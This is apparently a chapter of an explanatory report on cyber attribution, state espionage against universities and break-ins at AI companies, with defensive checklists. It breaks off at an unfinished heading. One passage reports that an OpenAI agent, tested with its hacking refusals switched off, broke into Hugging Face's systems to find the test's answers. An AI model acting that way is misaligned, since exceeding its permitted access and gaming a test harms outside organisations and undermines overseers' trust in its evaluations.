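A second clue helps only if it is independent of the first. Finding another tool that is equally strong evidence for A would then raise the odds in A's favour from 8 to 1 to 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if the tools come in the same package, anyone who has one has them all, so even a long list of matching tools may amount to a single piece of evidence.

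### How sure the accuser is, and of what

American intelligence agencies use two scales that readers easily confuse. The first expresses probability, with "likely" meaning roughly 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. The second rates the basis for the judgement. "High confidence" means good information, usually from several sources. "Moderate confidence" means credible information without enough corroboration, and "low confidence" means fragmentary or doubtful information.

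In the example above, 89% would count as "very likely". Confidence in that estimate would depend on the evidence that A used the tool in 80% of its operations. If the 80% figure came from five old cases, an analyst should say "very likely, with low confidence".

Companies borrow these words but may not define them the same way. In November 2025 Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state group was behind the campaign it calls GTG-1002, while its September 2026 report mentions only a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. Some security firms have more formal methods. TrendAI's *Threat attribution framework*, for example, scores each piece of evidence and ties the total to a confidence level. This makes one firm's judgements more consistent, but it does not make them comparable with another's.

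The accuser may also be very sure of a rather weak claim. Usage varies, but the common phrases differ roughly as follows:

| Wording | What it claims | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" a state's interests | The state would have wanted the result | A plausible motive |
| "Linked to" a state | The hackers resemble a group already tied to that state | Matching tools, servers or habits, and a sound earlier attribution |
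| "Sponsored by" a state | The state pays, equips or protects the hackers | Contracts, payments or other signs of support |
| "Directed by" a state | An official told the hackers what to do | Orders, messages or a witness |
| "Carried out by" a state | The hackers are government staff | Their identities and their employer |

An attack can be consistent with the interests of five governments at once, so the claim at one end of the table is far weaker than the claim at the other, that a particular office ordered the attack. Contractors who hack on their own initiative also complicate attribution, because a state may buy what they steal without having ordered the theft.

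Anthropic's report uses cautious wording about a Russian-speaking operator in a case it calls GTG-20006. It describes the operator's methods and targets as "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage", and its attribution as consistent with public reports linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard. The heading above the case, "Russian espionage", implies a stronger claim than the text makes.

As Eichensehr (2020) notes in the *UCLA Law Review*, the American crime of economic espionage requires a thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the government ordered the theft, though they may allege a closer connection. The US Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes three of the defendants in an earlier case as officers of a provincial state security department.

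### The American case against Xu Zewei

The prosecution of Xu Zewei for hacking universities is unusual because he is in American custody. According to the US news outlet Government Technology, a grand jury indicted Xu and an alleged accomplice, Zhang Yu, in 2023, and the court kept the indictment secret until July 2025, after Italian police had arrested Xu. Italy extradited him in April 2026.

The US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* sets out the alleged chain of command. Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock Network, which prosecutors describe as one of many companies that hacked for the Chinese government. Around 19 February 2020, he told an officer of the Shanghai State Security Bureau that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. About three days later, the officer told him to open the mailboxes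 of specific virologists and immunologists studying COVID-19. Xu later confirmed that he had the contents.

If these exchanges are genuine, they are evidence of government direction. But the department does not say in its announcement how investigators obtained them. They might have come from an intercept, a seized device or an informant, each with different weaknesses. The public cannot inspect the originals or see what came before and after.

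Outsiders can check more of the later part of the case, which concerns the "Hafnium" attacks on Microsoft's email servers in early 2021. Microsoft disclosed the campaign at the time, and security firms released tools for detecting it, so many victims could confirm that intruders had installed web shells, small programs for controlling a server remotely. Prosecutors say only the Hafnium group used these web shells at the time. Like the invented tool before its publication, the web shells therefore link the break-ins to each other, but they do not show who gave the orders.

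Xu pleaded not guilty and says the Italian police detained the wrong man, according to Cluley's *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United States had fabricated the case, according to Daily Excelsior's *China condemns Italy over extradition of Chinese National to US*. NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese government, reports in *Italy Extradites to US a Chinese National Suspected of Hacking for Beijing* that the ministry left this exchange out of its official transcript.

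The court scheduled a jury trial for 6 July 2026, according to *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости based on court papers. In October, Greig (2026) reported in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker* that Zhang was still at large. The article mentioned Xu's extradition but no verdict.

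Even a conviction might not settle whether a government directed Xu. The nine counts cover fraud, unauthorised access, damage to computers and identity theft, and none of them requires proof that a government was involved.

### China's accusations against the NSA

#### Northwestern Polytechnical University

In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security firm Qihoo 360 accused the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, an aerospace and defence university. They alleged that the unit stole over 140 gigabytes of data, according to *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). Times Higher Education reported that they also accused 13 people in the United States and cited more than 60 contracts.

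Lina Lau, an Australian security researcher who writes as inversecos, collected the Chinese evidence in *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025). The investigators found 41 tools. Sixteen matched tools from the Shadow Brokers leak, 23 were about 97% similar to leaked ones, and Qihoo 360 said it had seen the remaining two in other NSA attacks. So 39 of the 41 resembled software that had been public for about five years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) reports that some researchers doubted the accusation for a similar reason.

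The investigators replied that break-ins at the university before the leak had involved the same tools. That would be strong evidence, but they gave no further details, so nobody outside the investigation could check it.

The timing of the attacks is more persuasive. The investigators placed 98% of them between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. US Eastern time, with none at weekends, on Memorial Day or on Independence Day. Those hours are night in Xi'an, so they would suit any intruder who wanted to avoid the university's staff, but such an intruder would have no reason to stop for weekends and American holidays. The pattern points to somebody who keeps an American working calendar or was imitating one. Outsiders would need the complete logs to check whether the pattern is real.

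The attackers also used American English and an American keyboard, which are easy to fake. One attacker apparently ran a script with the wrong settings, and the error message exposed a directory name that the investigators associated with the NSA unit. The investigators could recognise the name only because it was already known outside the unit, so a careful impostor might have known it too.

Purchase records could have been the best evidence. The investigators said the NSA had bought four internet addresses through two cover companies, which they named, but they removed the last digits of each address before publication, so outsiders cannot look up its history. They did publish digital fingerprints of one spying program, SecondDate. Other organisations can use these to search their own systems for the same file, though finding it would not show who put it in Xi'an.

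Lau stresses that no independent source has verified the allegations. When The Washington Times (2025) asked the NSA about her analysis, a senior official criticised Chinese hacking at length but did not deny the break-in. Intelligence agencies often avoid confirming or denying operations, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence that the break-in happened.

The two governments' cases have different gaps. China published far more about the intruders' tools and habits than the US Department of Justice did in its announcement about Xu, but it published no message in which an American official orders the attack. The Americans described messages in which Chinese officials gave such orders, but did not explain where they got them. Xu's lawyers can challenge the American evidence in court, but no court is examining the Chinese evidence.

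#### The National Time Service Center

China offered less evidence for its second accusation. On 19 October 2025, the Ministry of State Security alleged in a WeChat post that the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that keeps the country's standard time. The ministry said the NSA had stolen data from staff members' phones in 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, then used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks and tried to get into a key timing system in 2023 and 2024.

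The ministry said it had evidence but did not include any in its post, according to Fortune's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). The ministry also did not name the phone brand. *China finds “irrefutable evidence” of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the ministry called its evidence "irrefutable", which is not a term from any confidence scale. The US embassy did not immediately comment.

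*Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025), an article in Chinese state media, lists power cuts and failed space launches among the possible consequences of sabotaging the clock. The possibility of these harms is not evidence that the intruders intended sabotage or that the NSA sent them.

American accusations can be just as hard to check when they first appear. In December 2026, the New York Times cited US officials who suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies with an AI tool called Artex. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* includes the Chinese embassy's reply, which accused others of spreading disinformation to smear China. Until someone publishes technical evidence, readers can judge the accusation only by the reputations of the newspaper and its sources.

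### Questions to ask about any attribution

1. Who is making the accusation, and what do they gain from it?
2. Do they name a program, a group, a person or a government, and does the evidence reach that far?
3. Do they claim that the attack suited a state, or that the state ordered it?
4. Could another suspect have had the same tools at the time?
5. Which clues are independent, and which would a single leak or a single forger explain?
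6. Can outsiders examine the files, full addresses, logs or original messages?
7. Has anybody with different interests and their own data reached the same conclusion?
8. Do the accused answer the specific evidence, issue a general denial or stay silent?

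## Espionage against universities and research institutes

State-linked groups have been breaking into universities since at least 2013, and some went undetected for weeks or years. Investigators can often reconstruct how the intruders got in and what they were looking for. Establishing what data they took is much harder, because careful intruders delete logs and old logs expire. The cases below exclude the intrusions that China blames on the NSA.

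### Iran's Mabna Institute

In March 2018 the United States charged and sanctioned nine Iranians linked to the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran. The hackers allegedly stole more than 31 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property from 144 American universities and 176 in 21 other countries, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Prosecutors said they worked for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

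According to the 2018 indictment, the hackers read up on professors' research and wrote to them, posing as colleagues at other universities who had liked a recent article. A link in the email led to a copy of the professor's university login page, which captured the password. Deseret News (2026) reports that the hackers targeted over 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000.

The stolen material included journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books. The indictment describes two websites that served customers in Iran. One sold the stolen papers, and the other sold access to university libraries through professors' accounts. Subscribers elsewhere could read much of this material legally, so the number of terabytes stolen is a poor measure of how much secret research Iran gained. The contents of the professors' mailboxes may have been more valuable than the library material.

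In August 2026 prosecutors expanded the case to 17 defendants, whom the US Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) describes as members of the Mabna Institute. Prosecutors now allege a hacking-for-hire business that took 31.5 terabytes, according to Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026). Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges 17 with cyber theft on behalf of Iranian government* reports that the number of foreign universities has risen only from 176 to 178. The public therefore learns more from the new charges about who took part than about what they stole.

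Iran rejected the 2018 accusations, and the charges did not stop the phishing. Five months after the first indictment, the security firm Secureworks found fake login pages for 76 universities in 14 countries and thought the same group was probably responsible.

### The Australian National University

The Australian National University (ANU) published an unusually detailed report on an intrusion into its network. In early November 2018, intruders got into the part of the network that holds staff, financial and student records, according to a summary of the report. The attack began with an email to a staff member, who only had to preview it for the hackers to get what they needed to enter the network (SBS, *Report finds hackers targeted ANU student data*). The hackers ran four phishing campaigns in all and used hijacked web servers and outdated systems to send the data out (Digital Watch, *Report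 of data breach released by Australian National University*).

The intruders were active for about six weeks. Nobody noticed until April 2019, when staff searching the network for signs of a break-in found suspicious traffic. iStart's *ANU outlines methods behind latest attack* dates the discovery of the data breach itself to 17 May, more than six months after the first email. The vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, said the university would have missed the intrusion without the upgrades it made after an earlier one.

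The university first feared that the hackers had copied up to 19 years of personal records, including bank and passport details. Its *Annual Report 2019* states that they took a limited portion of that data, but investigators could not determine exactly which records. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had misused the stolen data.

This case often appears in lists of Chinese espionage, but the university was "not able to attribute" the attack, according to Times Higher Education's *Personal data seized in Australian National University hack*. The intrusion that press reports blamed on Chinese hackers was the earlier one. Schmidt called the new attack shocking in its sophistication. That may be true of the first email, but *ANU outlines "shockingly sophisticated" cyber attack* (Bushell-Embling, 2019) also describes basic lapses, such as old email systems and servers running expired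 trial software. The university began upgrading its security after the report. There is some evidence that the same hackers tried to get back in.

### COVID-19 vaccine research

In July 2020 British, American and Canadian agencies accused the Russian group APT29 of attacking organisations that were developing COVID-19 vaccines. The hackers scanned the organisations' internet addresses for known flaws, broke in with publicly available exploits, and installed their own programs, WellMess and WellMail, to run commands and move files. Prompt patching would have fixed many of these flaws.

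Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered it "almost certain" that the group belonged to Russian intelligence, but only "highly likely" that it was seeking COVID-19 research. The agencies did not name the victims or report what the hackers took. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia had nothing to do with the attacks.

The American case against Xu Zewei also concerns the alleged targeting of COVID-19 research, but by the Chinese government. If, as alleged, a Chinese security officer gave orders to open particular scientists' mailboxes, the officer wanted to know what those scientists were writing months before much of it could appear in a journal.

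### Two years inside medical research: UNC6508

The fullest public account of espionage against research institutions is Google's *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026). It describes a group that Google calls UNC6508. "UNC" marks a cluster of activity that the company has not yet fully classified. The group's targets included hospitals, academic centres, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators in North America. Google found compromised organisations in the United States and Canada but did not name them.

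In September 2023, according to the report, the hackers broke into a medical research institution's server for REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to run surveys and databases. Google could not confirm how they got in, but the group probed several organisations for old versions of REDCap with known flaws. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running beside the current one, so an institution can install every update and still be exposed if it doesn't remove the previous version.

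Once inside, the hackers searched for passwords and installed a web shell. Three months later they added a program that Google calls INFINITERED, which they hid inside REDCap's own files. It did three things:

- It copied itself into each new version of REDCap during the upgrade, so routine updates did not remove it.
- It recorded the usernames and passwords that people typed at login, and stored them in encrypted form in an ordinary REDCap database table.
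- It let the hackers run commands, search the database and transfer files by sending instructions inside a browser cookie.

The hackers collected passwords this way for over a year. They then used some of the passwords to get into an administrator's account outside REDCap, where the same credentials worked.

From there they could steal email without malicious software. Many office email systems let administrators set "content compliance" rules, for example to stop patients' records from leaving the organisation. The hackers created a rule named "Patroit" (a misspelling), which searched messages for certain words, addresses and phone numbers and sent a blind copy of each match to a Gmail account. Such a rule applies by default to everyone in an organisational unit, so the hackers could watch many mailboxes without opening any of them. Google had not previously seen a China-linked group steal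 data this way.

The rule had nearly 150 search terms, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. The terms covered geopolitical strategy, the American military command for the Indo-Pacific, AI, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and medical research. One was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. If the outbreak prompted the hackers to add the word, they were still revising their list almost two years after they broke in.

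Google published the subjects of the search terms, but not how many emails matched them. The staff of a medical institution probably write little about military strategy in the Pacific, so the list is better evidence of what the hackers wanted than of what they found. Google suggests that the list's breadth may mean there were other victims outside medicine.

The company has "high confidence" that UNC6508 was responsible, based on shared servers, the repeated use of INFINITERED and the choice of victims. This evidence mainly shows that one group carried out the intrusions. The published evidence for a link to China is weaker, since it is largely that the group's interests match Beijing's. An analyst at Google also told Reuters that the methods were broadly consistent with earlier Chinese-linked activity. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond, and Beijing regularly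 denies carrying out or condoning such hacking.

Google disabled the Gmail account and notified the organisations it had found. The last activity it reports at the medical institution was in November 2025, 26 months after the break-in.

#### What would have revealed it sooner

The forwarding rule was the easiest trace to spot. An automatic alert for new rules that send mail outside the organisation could have exposed it on its first day, if the alert went to more than one administrator. But the hackers had already been inside for over a year when the rule was created.

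The hackers could have been detected earlier on the REDCap server, where they had added a file called "help.php" and altered the files that handle logins and upgrades. Comparing the server's files with a clean copy from REDCap's makers would have revealed the changes at any time after the first three months. The clean copy would have had to come from outside the server, because INFINITERED tampered with new versions as they arrived.

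Two cheap measures might have confined the hackers to REDCap. If the administrator had used a different password for each system, the stolen one would have been useless elsewhere. Google also recommends a second login step that resists phishing, such as a physical security key.

The hackers connected through American internet addresses, including that of a hijacked router, so an alarm for foreign logins would not have helped. A check for logins from networks the administrator had never used would have had a better chance of catching them.

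### Attacks on university mail servers

Other groups attacked the mail equipment itself. From October 2022, a group that the security firm Mandiant calls UNC4841 exploited a zero-day in an email-filtering device made by the American company Barracuda. Barracuda discovered the flaw in May 2023 and, unusually, told affected customers to replace the device. Mandiant judged that the group worked for the Chinese government. Nearly a third of the affected organisations were government agencies, but the hackers also targeted scientists in theoretical mathematics, applied physics, public health and nuclear science, as CRN's *China likely also sought intellectual property in Barracuda attacks* reports. A researcher at the email security firm Proofpoint saw a match between the targets and four of the ten priority sectors in China's industrial strategy, "Made in China 2025". This suggests that the hackers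 were interested in technology as well as government secrets, though it does not prove that anyone ordered the theft of a particular technology.

Known software flaws are often enough for hackers to enter a university. Since May 2026, Proofpoint has tracked a suspected Chinese group, UNK_MassTraction, that exploits such flaws in Roundcube, a webmail program. Its victims are physics and engineering departments in the United States and Canada. A professor only has to open an email for hidden code to steal passwords and login data, and the hackers then use a second flaw to take control of the mail server. National Law Review's *Threat Actors Aligned with China Attacking U.S. University Physics + Engineering Depts* (2026) explains that recipients did not think of reporting the messages because they looked like dull marketing or spam.

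SC Media's *Suspected Chinese spies target universities with Roundcube exploit* (2026) reports that Proofpoint saw fewer than ten universities under attack but estimates that the total could be in the dozens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Suspected Chinese Threat Group Targets Universities via Vulnerable Roundcube Servers* reports that the hackers probably chose departments partly because their servers were vulnerable, and used them as a way into the wider network. A department that considers its research harmless may therefore still be worth attacking if its server connects to the rest of the university.

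### Phishing AI researchers and policy experts

#### SugarGh0st in 2024

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user with technical problems emailed a few people who worked on AI. The email had an attachment called "some problems.zip". Opening the file inside would have displayed a document listing error messages and, in the background, installed SugarGh0st, a remote-control program that could record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files.

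Proofpoint's *Security Brief* counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to a single leading American AI organisation. That October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) confirmed that OpenAI employees were among the targets. The company had learned of the emails from an outside tip and found that its filters had kept them out of employees' corporate inboxes. The hackers had also written to personal accounts, which a company's filters do not protect, and OpenAI's report does not cover what happened to those messages.

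Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably after unpublished information about generative AI, since they asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel". The firm acknowledged that its attribution was weak, because it rested only on traces of Chinese in the hackers' material, which suggested that the operators spoke Chinese. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary". Bloomberg (2024) noted that China's government has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations and accused outsiders of organising smear campaigns.

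#### TA419 in 2026

Two years later, a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China was approaching people who write about AI policy. The group has phished think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms with links to the United States or Japan since at least April 2025, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. Proofpoint sees the group's interest in AI policy as an extension of its usual focus on defence, energy and foreign policy.

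In February 2026 the group posed as a senior employee of Anthropic and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) reports that the group then ran several campaigns in July. From 8 July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science office, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The emails invited recipients to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a supposed Senate report on AI export controls and supply chains.

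The first email contained no malicious link, so a filter had little to catch. Only people who replied received one. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes what came next:

1. The link led to a page that looked like a shared folder on Microsoft's OneDrive service and contained documents on the promised subject.
2. When the visitor clicked on a document, a Chrome login window seemed to open. It was actually a drawing of a window inside the page.
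3. The page passed whatever the visitor typed to Microsoft's real servers, including any one-time code, so the login succeeded.
4. The hackers captured the session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser signed in. With it they could use the account without logging in again.

One-time codes do not stop this kind of attack, because the victim gives the hackers the code and they use it immediately. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which are digital keys tied to the address of the real website. A passkey for Microsoft will not work on a page with another address, however convincing the page looks.

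Reuters identified one of the targets as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the invitation from "Parker" seemed slightly off, asked others in the field and discovered the fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*. The real Parker knew of two people who had received such messages. According to Proofpoint, the hackers targeted fewer than ten people in a handful of organisations. Neither Reuters nor Help Net Security reports that anyone lost an account.

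Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers and targets. Export controls, one of the subjects in the emails, affect China more directly than most countries, though many governments would like to know Washington's plans for AI. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment on the report, and Beijing has long denied cyber espionage.

The method had also been used before. In July and August 2025 another Chinese group, TA415, posed as the chair of the US House committee on competition with China to reach think tanks and academics who specialise in trade. The Hacker News' *Chinese TA415 Uses VS Code Remote Tunnels to Spy* (2025) describes how the group's emails installed a program that opened a connection through Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's popular tool for programmers. Such a connection might not look unusual on a computer scientist's machine. According to the law firm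 Paul Hastings, Iranian hackers pose as journalists or scholars, and North Korean hackers pose as reporters who want a comment. Academics routinely answer such requests from strangers as part of their job.

### What the hackers were after

| Case | What the hackers apparently wanted | What they are known or alleged to have got |
|---|---|---|
| Mabna Institute | Academic papers, library access, email | About 8,000 professors' accounts and 31.5 terabytes |
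| Australian National University | Unclear | Some personal records, amount unknown |
| APT29, vaccine research | COVID-19 research | Not published |
| UNC6508 | Defence, AI, cyber and medical information | Passwords and an unknown number of emails |
| UNK_MassTraction | Physics and engineering research, access to networks | Passwords and control of mail servers |
| SugarGh0st | Unpublished information about generative AI | Nothing reported |
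| TA419 | AI policy plans | Nothing reported |

Only the SugarGh0st emails were clearly aimed at AI technology, and their targets worked with an AI company. UNC6508's search terms included AI in a long list of subjects, mostly related to defence and technology. The physics departments and vaccine laboratories had no particular connection with AI. A university that protects only its AI laboratory would therefore have missed most of these attacks, including UNC6508's, which began on a server for medical surveys.

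Proofpoint concluded that TA419's choice of victims suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". A government that stole a draft on export controls could learn which chips to buy before a ban, or which officials are still undecided.

The hackers also collected information about people. UNC6508's search terms included the email addresses and phone numbers of individuals in defence, technology and medicine. Contact details and old correspondence help spies write further false invitations, and personal records like those at ANU could help them identify staff with debts or family abroad. There is no public evidence that anyone used the ANU records this way.

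Academics may also be only one target of a larger operation. Cisco Talos, the research arm of an American network company, was investigating phishing against Taiwan's academics and think tanks in March 2026 when it found a campaign that had affected or targeted 16 organisations in eight Asian countries. Many of the others were government bodies (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*).

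The known cases are probably not typical, because noisy or careless hackers are easier to catch. So the lack of publicly reported thefts of AI research from universities is weak evidence that none has happened.

### Warning signs for a research institution

None of these signs proves that a state is involved, and most have innocent explanations. They are worth checking because each relates to something hackers did in the cases above.

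| Sign | Case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| An eminent stranger offers a seat on a committee or asks for comments | TA419 | Contact the person through an address or phone number from another source |
| A login window opens after a click on a shared document | TA419 | Try to drag it outside the browser window; a drawn window will not move past the edge |
| An unknown user sends a compressed file and asks for help | SugarGh0st | Leave it unopened and pass it to the security team |
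| One library account downloads thousands of papers | Mabna | Ask the account's owner, who may be collecting texts for research |
| A new rule copies or forwards mail to an outside address | UNC6508 | Ask a second administrator who created it and why |
| A web program has unfamiliar files, or old versions are still running | UNC6508 | Compare it with a clean copy and delete the old versions |
| An administrator signs in from a new network, even in the same country | UNC6508 | Call the administrator |
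| A forgotten server starts sending data out | ANU | Disconnect it, but keep its disk and logs for investigators |
| Programmers' remote-access tools run on a machine whose owner does not program | TA415 | Ask the owner, then look for tasks that restart the tool |

Staff need an easy way to report suspicious activity, including emails that look like ordinary spam. The emails in the Roundcube attacks looked like boring advertisements, which helped the attackers because people rarely report those. If five physicists report the same advertisement on one morning, the security team has a reason to check the mail server.

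Universities and research institutes should keep their logs for longer than intrusions last. UNC6508 was active at the medical institution for 26 months, so an institution that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the record of the break-in long before anyone looked for it. They should also send logs to a separate machine, where an intruder who controls the original server cannot delete them.

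A university may first learn of an attack from an outsider. OpenAI heard about the SugarGh0st emails from a tip, and Google notified the organisations UNC6508 had broken into. Universities should publish an address for security reports and make sure somebody reads it, even during the holidays. Whoever receives a warning should confirm it by calling the sender on a number found independently, because fake warnings about hacked accounts are a common phishing lure.

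## Break-ins and insider theft at AI companies

In the best-documented theft from an AI company, a Google engineer copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account. Outsiders have also got into companies' email, internal discussions and suppliers' systems, and a small group used an Anthropic model that the company had not released to the public. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of model weights from a leading AI company.

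### No confirmed theft of model weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on advanced AI, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since.

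The finding depends on what counts as theft and as confirmation, because model weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. A year later, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. In both cases the leaker had apparently received the file legitimately.

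The break-in at NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-making software, comes closer to a confirmed theft of model weights. In October 2022 the company confirmed that intruders had got into its code repositories, and files that circulated afterwards included its image models. But its statement mentioned only software and source code, so it did not confirm that weights were stolen. None of these models was the most capable of its time.

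#### Why silence proves little

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft. A government could secretly run a stolen model on its own computers. Companies that notice a theft may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 intrusion described below. Companies also do a poor job of warning each other. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked better sharing of incidents and threat intelligence as the second most important priority in AI security.

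The lack of public reports isn't evidence of a secret theft either. Attackers may have tried and failed, or chosen easier ways to get a similar model, such as distillation or downloading an open-weight model.

How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on the kind of thief. Take an analyst who starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that somebody has stolen a leading model. Criminals would probably demand a ransom or offer the file for sale, so perhaps 80% of their thefts would become public. If the analyst is worried about criminals, hearing of no theft should reduce the 20% to:

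(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

If only 10% of thefts by governments become public, an analyst worried about governments should hardly change the estimate:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two results is real. It matters because companies' defences are also weakest against governments. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a document from the company, reports that Anthropic designed its protection of model weights to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that use new zero-days. The company thinks no leading developer can currently stop those attackers.

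### Break-ins from outside

#### OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024. According to its sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The company has not published the evidence for that judgement.

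Nobody outside the company knows how valuable the discussions were. A forum post may contain only gossip about a project, but it may also reveal which of several expensive experiments worked, which a competitor could use without seeing the code. This makes the intrusion the clearest public example of an outsider gaining access to the kind of material that contains algorithmic secrets.

In 2024, the suspected Chinese group behind the SugarGh0st malware sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees. The attack apparently failed, at least against the company's own mailboxes.

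#### Microsoft's email

Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as an example of other breaches at leading AI companies. The best-known recent intrusion into Microsoft's own mail was by Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group also accused of targeting vaccine research. Starting in late November 2023, the group tried likely passwords against many accounts, and one worked on an old test account that had no second login step. The hackers used that account's permissions to reach the mailboxes of some senior managers and some security and legal staff.

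Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. In March the company said the group had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

According to Microsoft, the hackers first searched the mailboxes for what the company knew about them, so they do not seem to have been looking for AI technology. But an attacker who wanted AI secrets could have begun the same way, through an account that probably nobody considered important.

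#### An intruder that was not a person

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Afonin (2026) reports in *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* that the agent entered through the company's data pipeline and reached part of the systems that run its service. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible.

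Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. The company had been running an internal test with its models' refusals to hack switched off, and the agent had gone looking for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to the German broadcaster DW. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue had suspected a leading AI company because of the agent's sophistication. Some investigators might have taken that sophistication as a sign of a government, and without OpenAI's admission the case could have been listed as a suspected state attack.

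### Attacks through suppliers and shared software

AI companies build their systems partly from free software that strangers maintain, and they buy training data and testing from outside firms. In a *supply-chain attack*, intruders compromise one of these suppliers to reach its customers. The customers then install the malicious code themselves, often automatically.

#### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM is a popular open-source library that connects programs to AI services. It handles the keys to those services, so an attacker who controls it can collect passwords from many companies at once. In March 2026 hackers slipped malicious code into it. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated processes for building and testing software.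 These figures indicate how far the code spread, but not how many organisations lost anything valuable.

One victim was Mercor, a start-up worth $10 billion that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the breach, but that claims that it exposed customers' datasets and secret projects remained unconfirmed. A successful attack on such a supplier could reveal what several competing companies are trying to teach their models.

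The Record, a cybersecurity news site, links the LiteLLM attack to the group TeamPCP. A different gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and Mercor did not immediately respond to the claim. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate what they hold, so the size of the theft is uncertain. Meta nevertheless stopped working with Mercor, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). None of these accounts links the attack to a government.

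#### Axios

At the end of the same month, attackers took over the account of a programmer who maintains Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, and published altered versions of the library. Axios has no particular connection with AI. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group that hacks mainly for money.

OpenAI later disclosed that an automated process for its Mac apps had downloaded and run the altered code. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole it could have passed off a malicious program as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificate as a precaution and found no evidence that the attackers had taken data or altered its products.

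#### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

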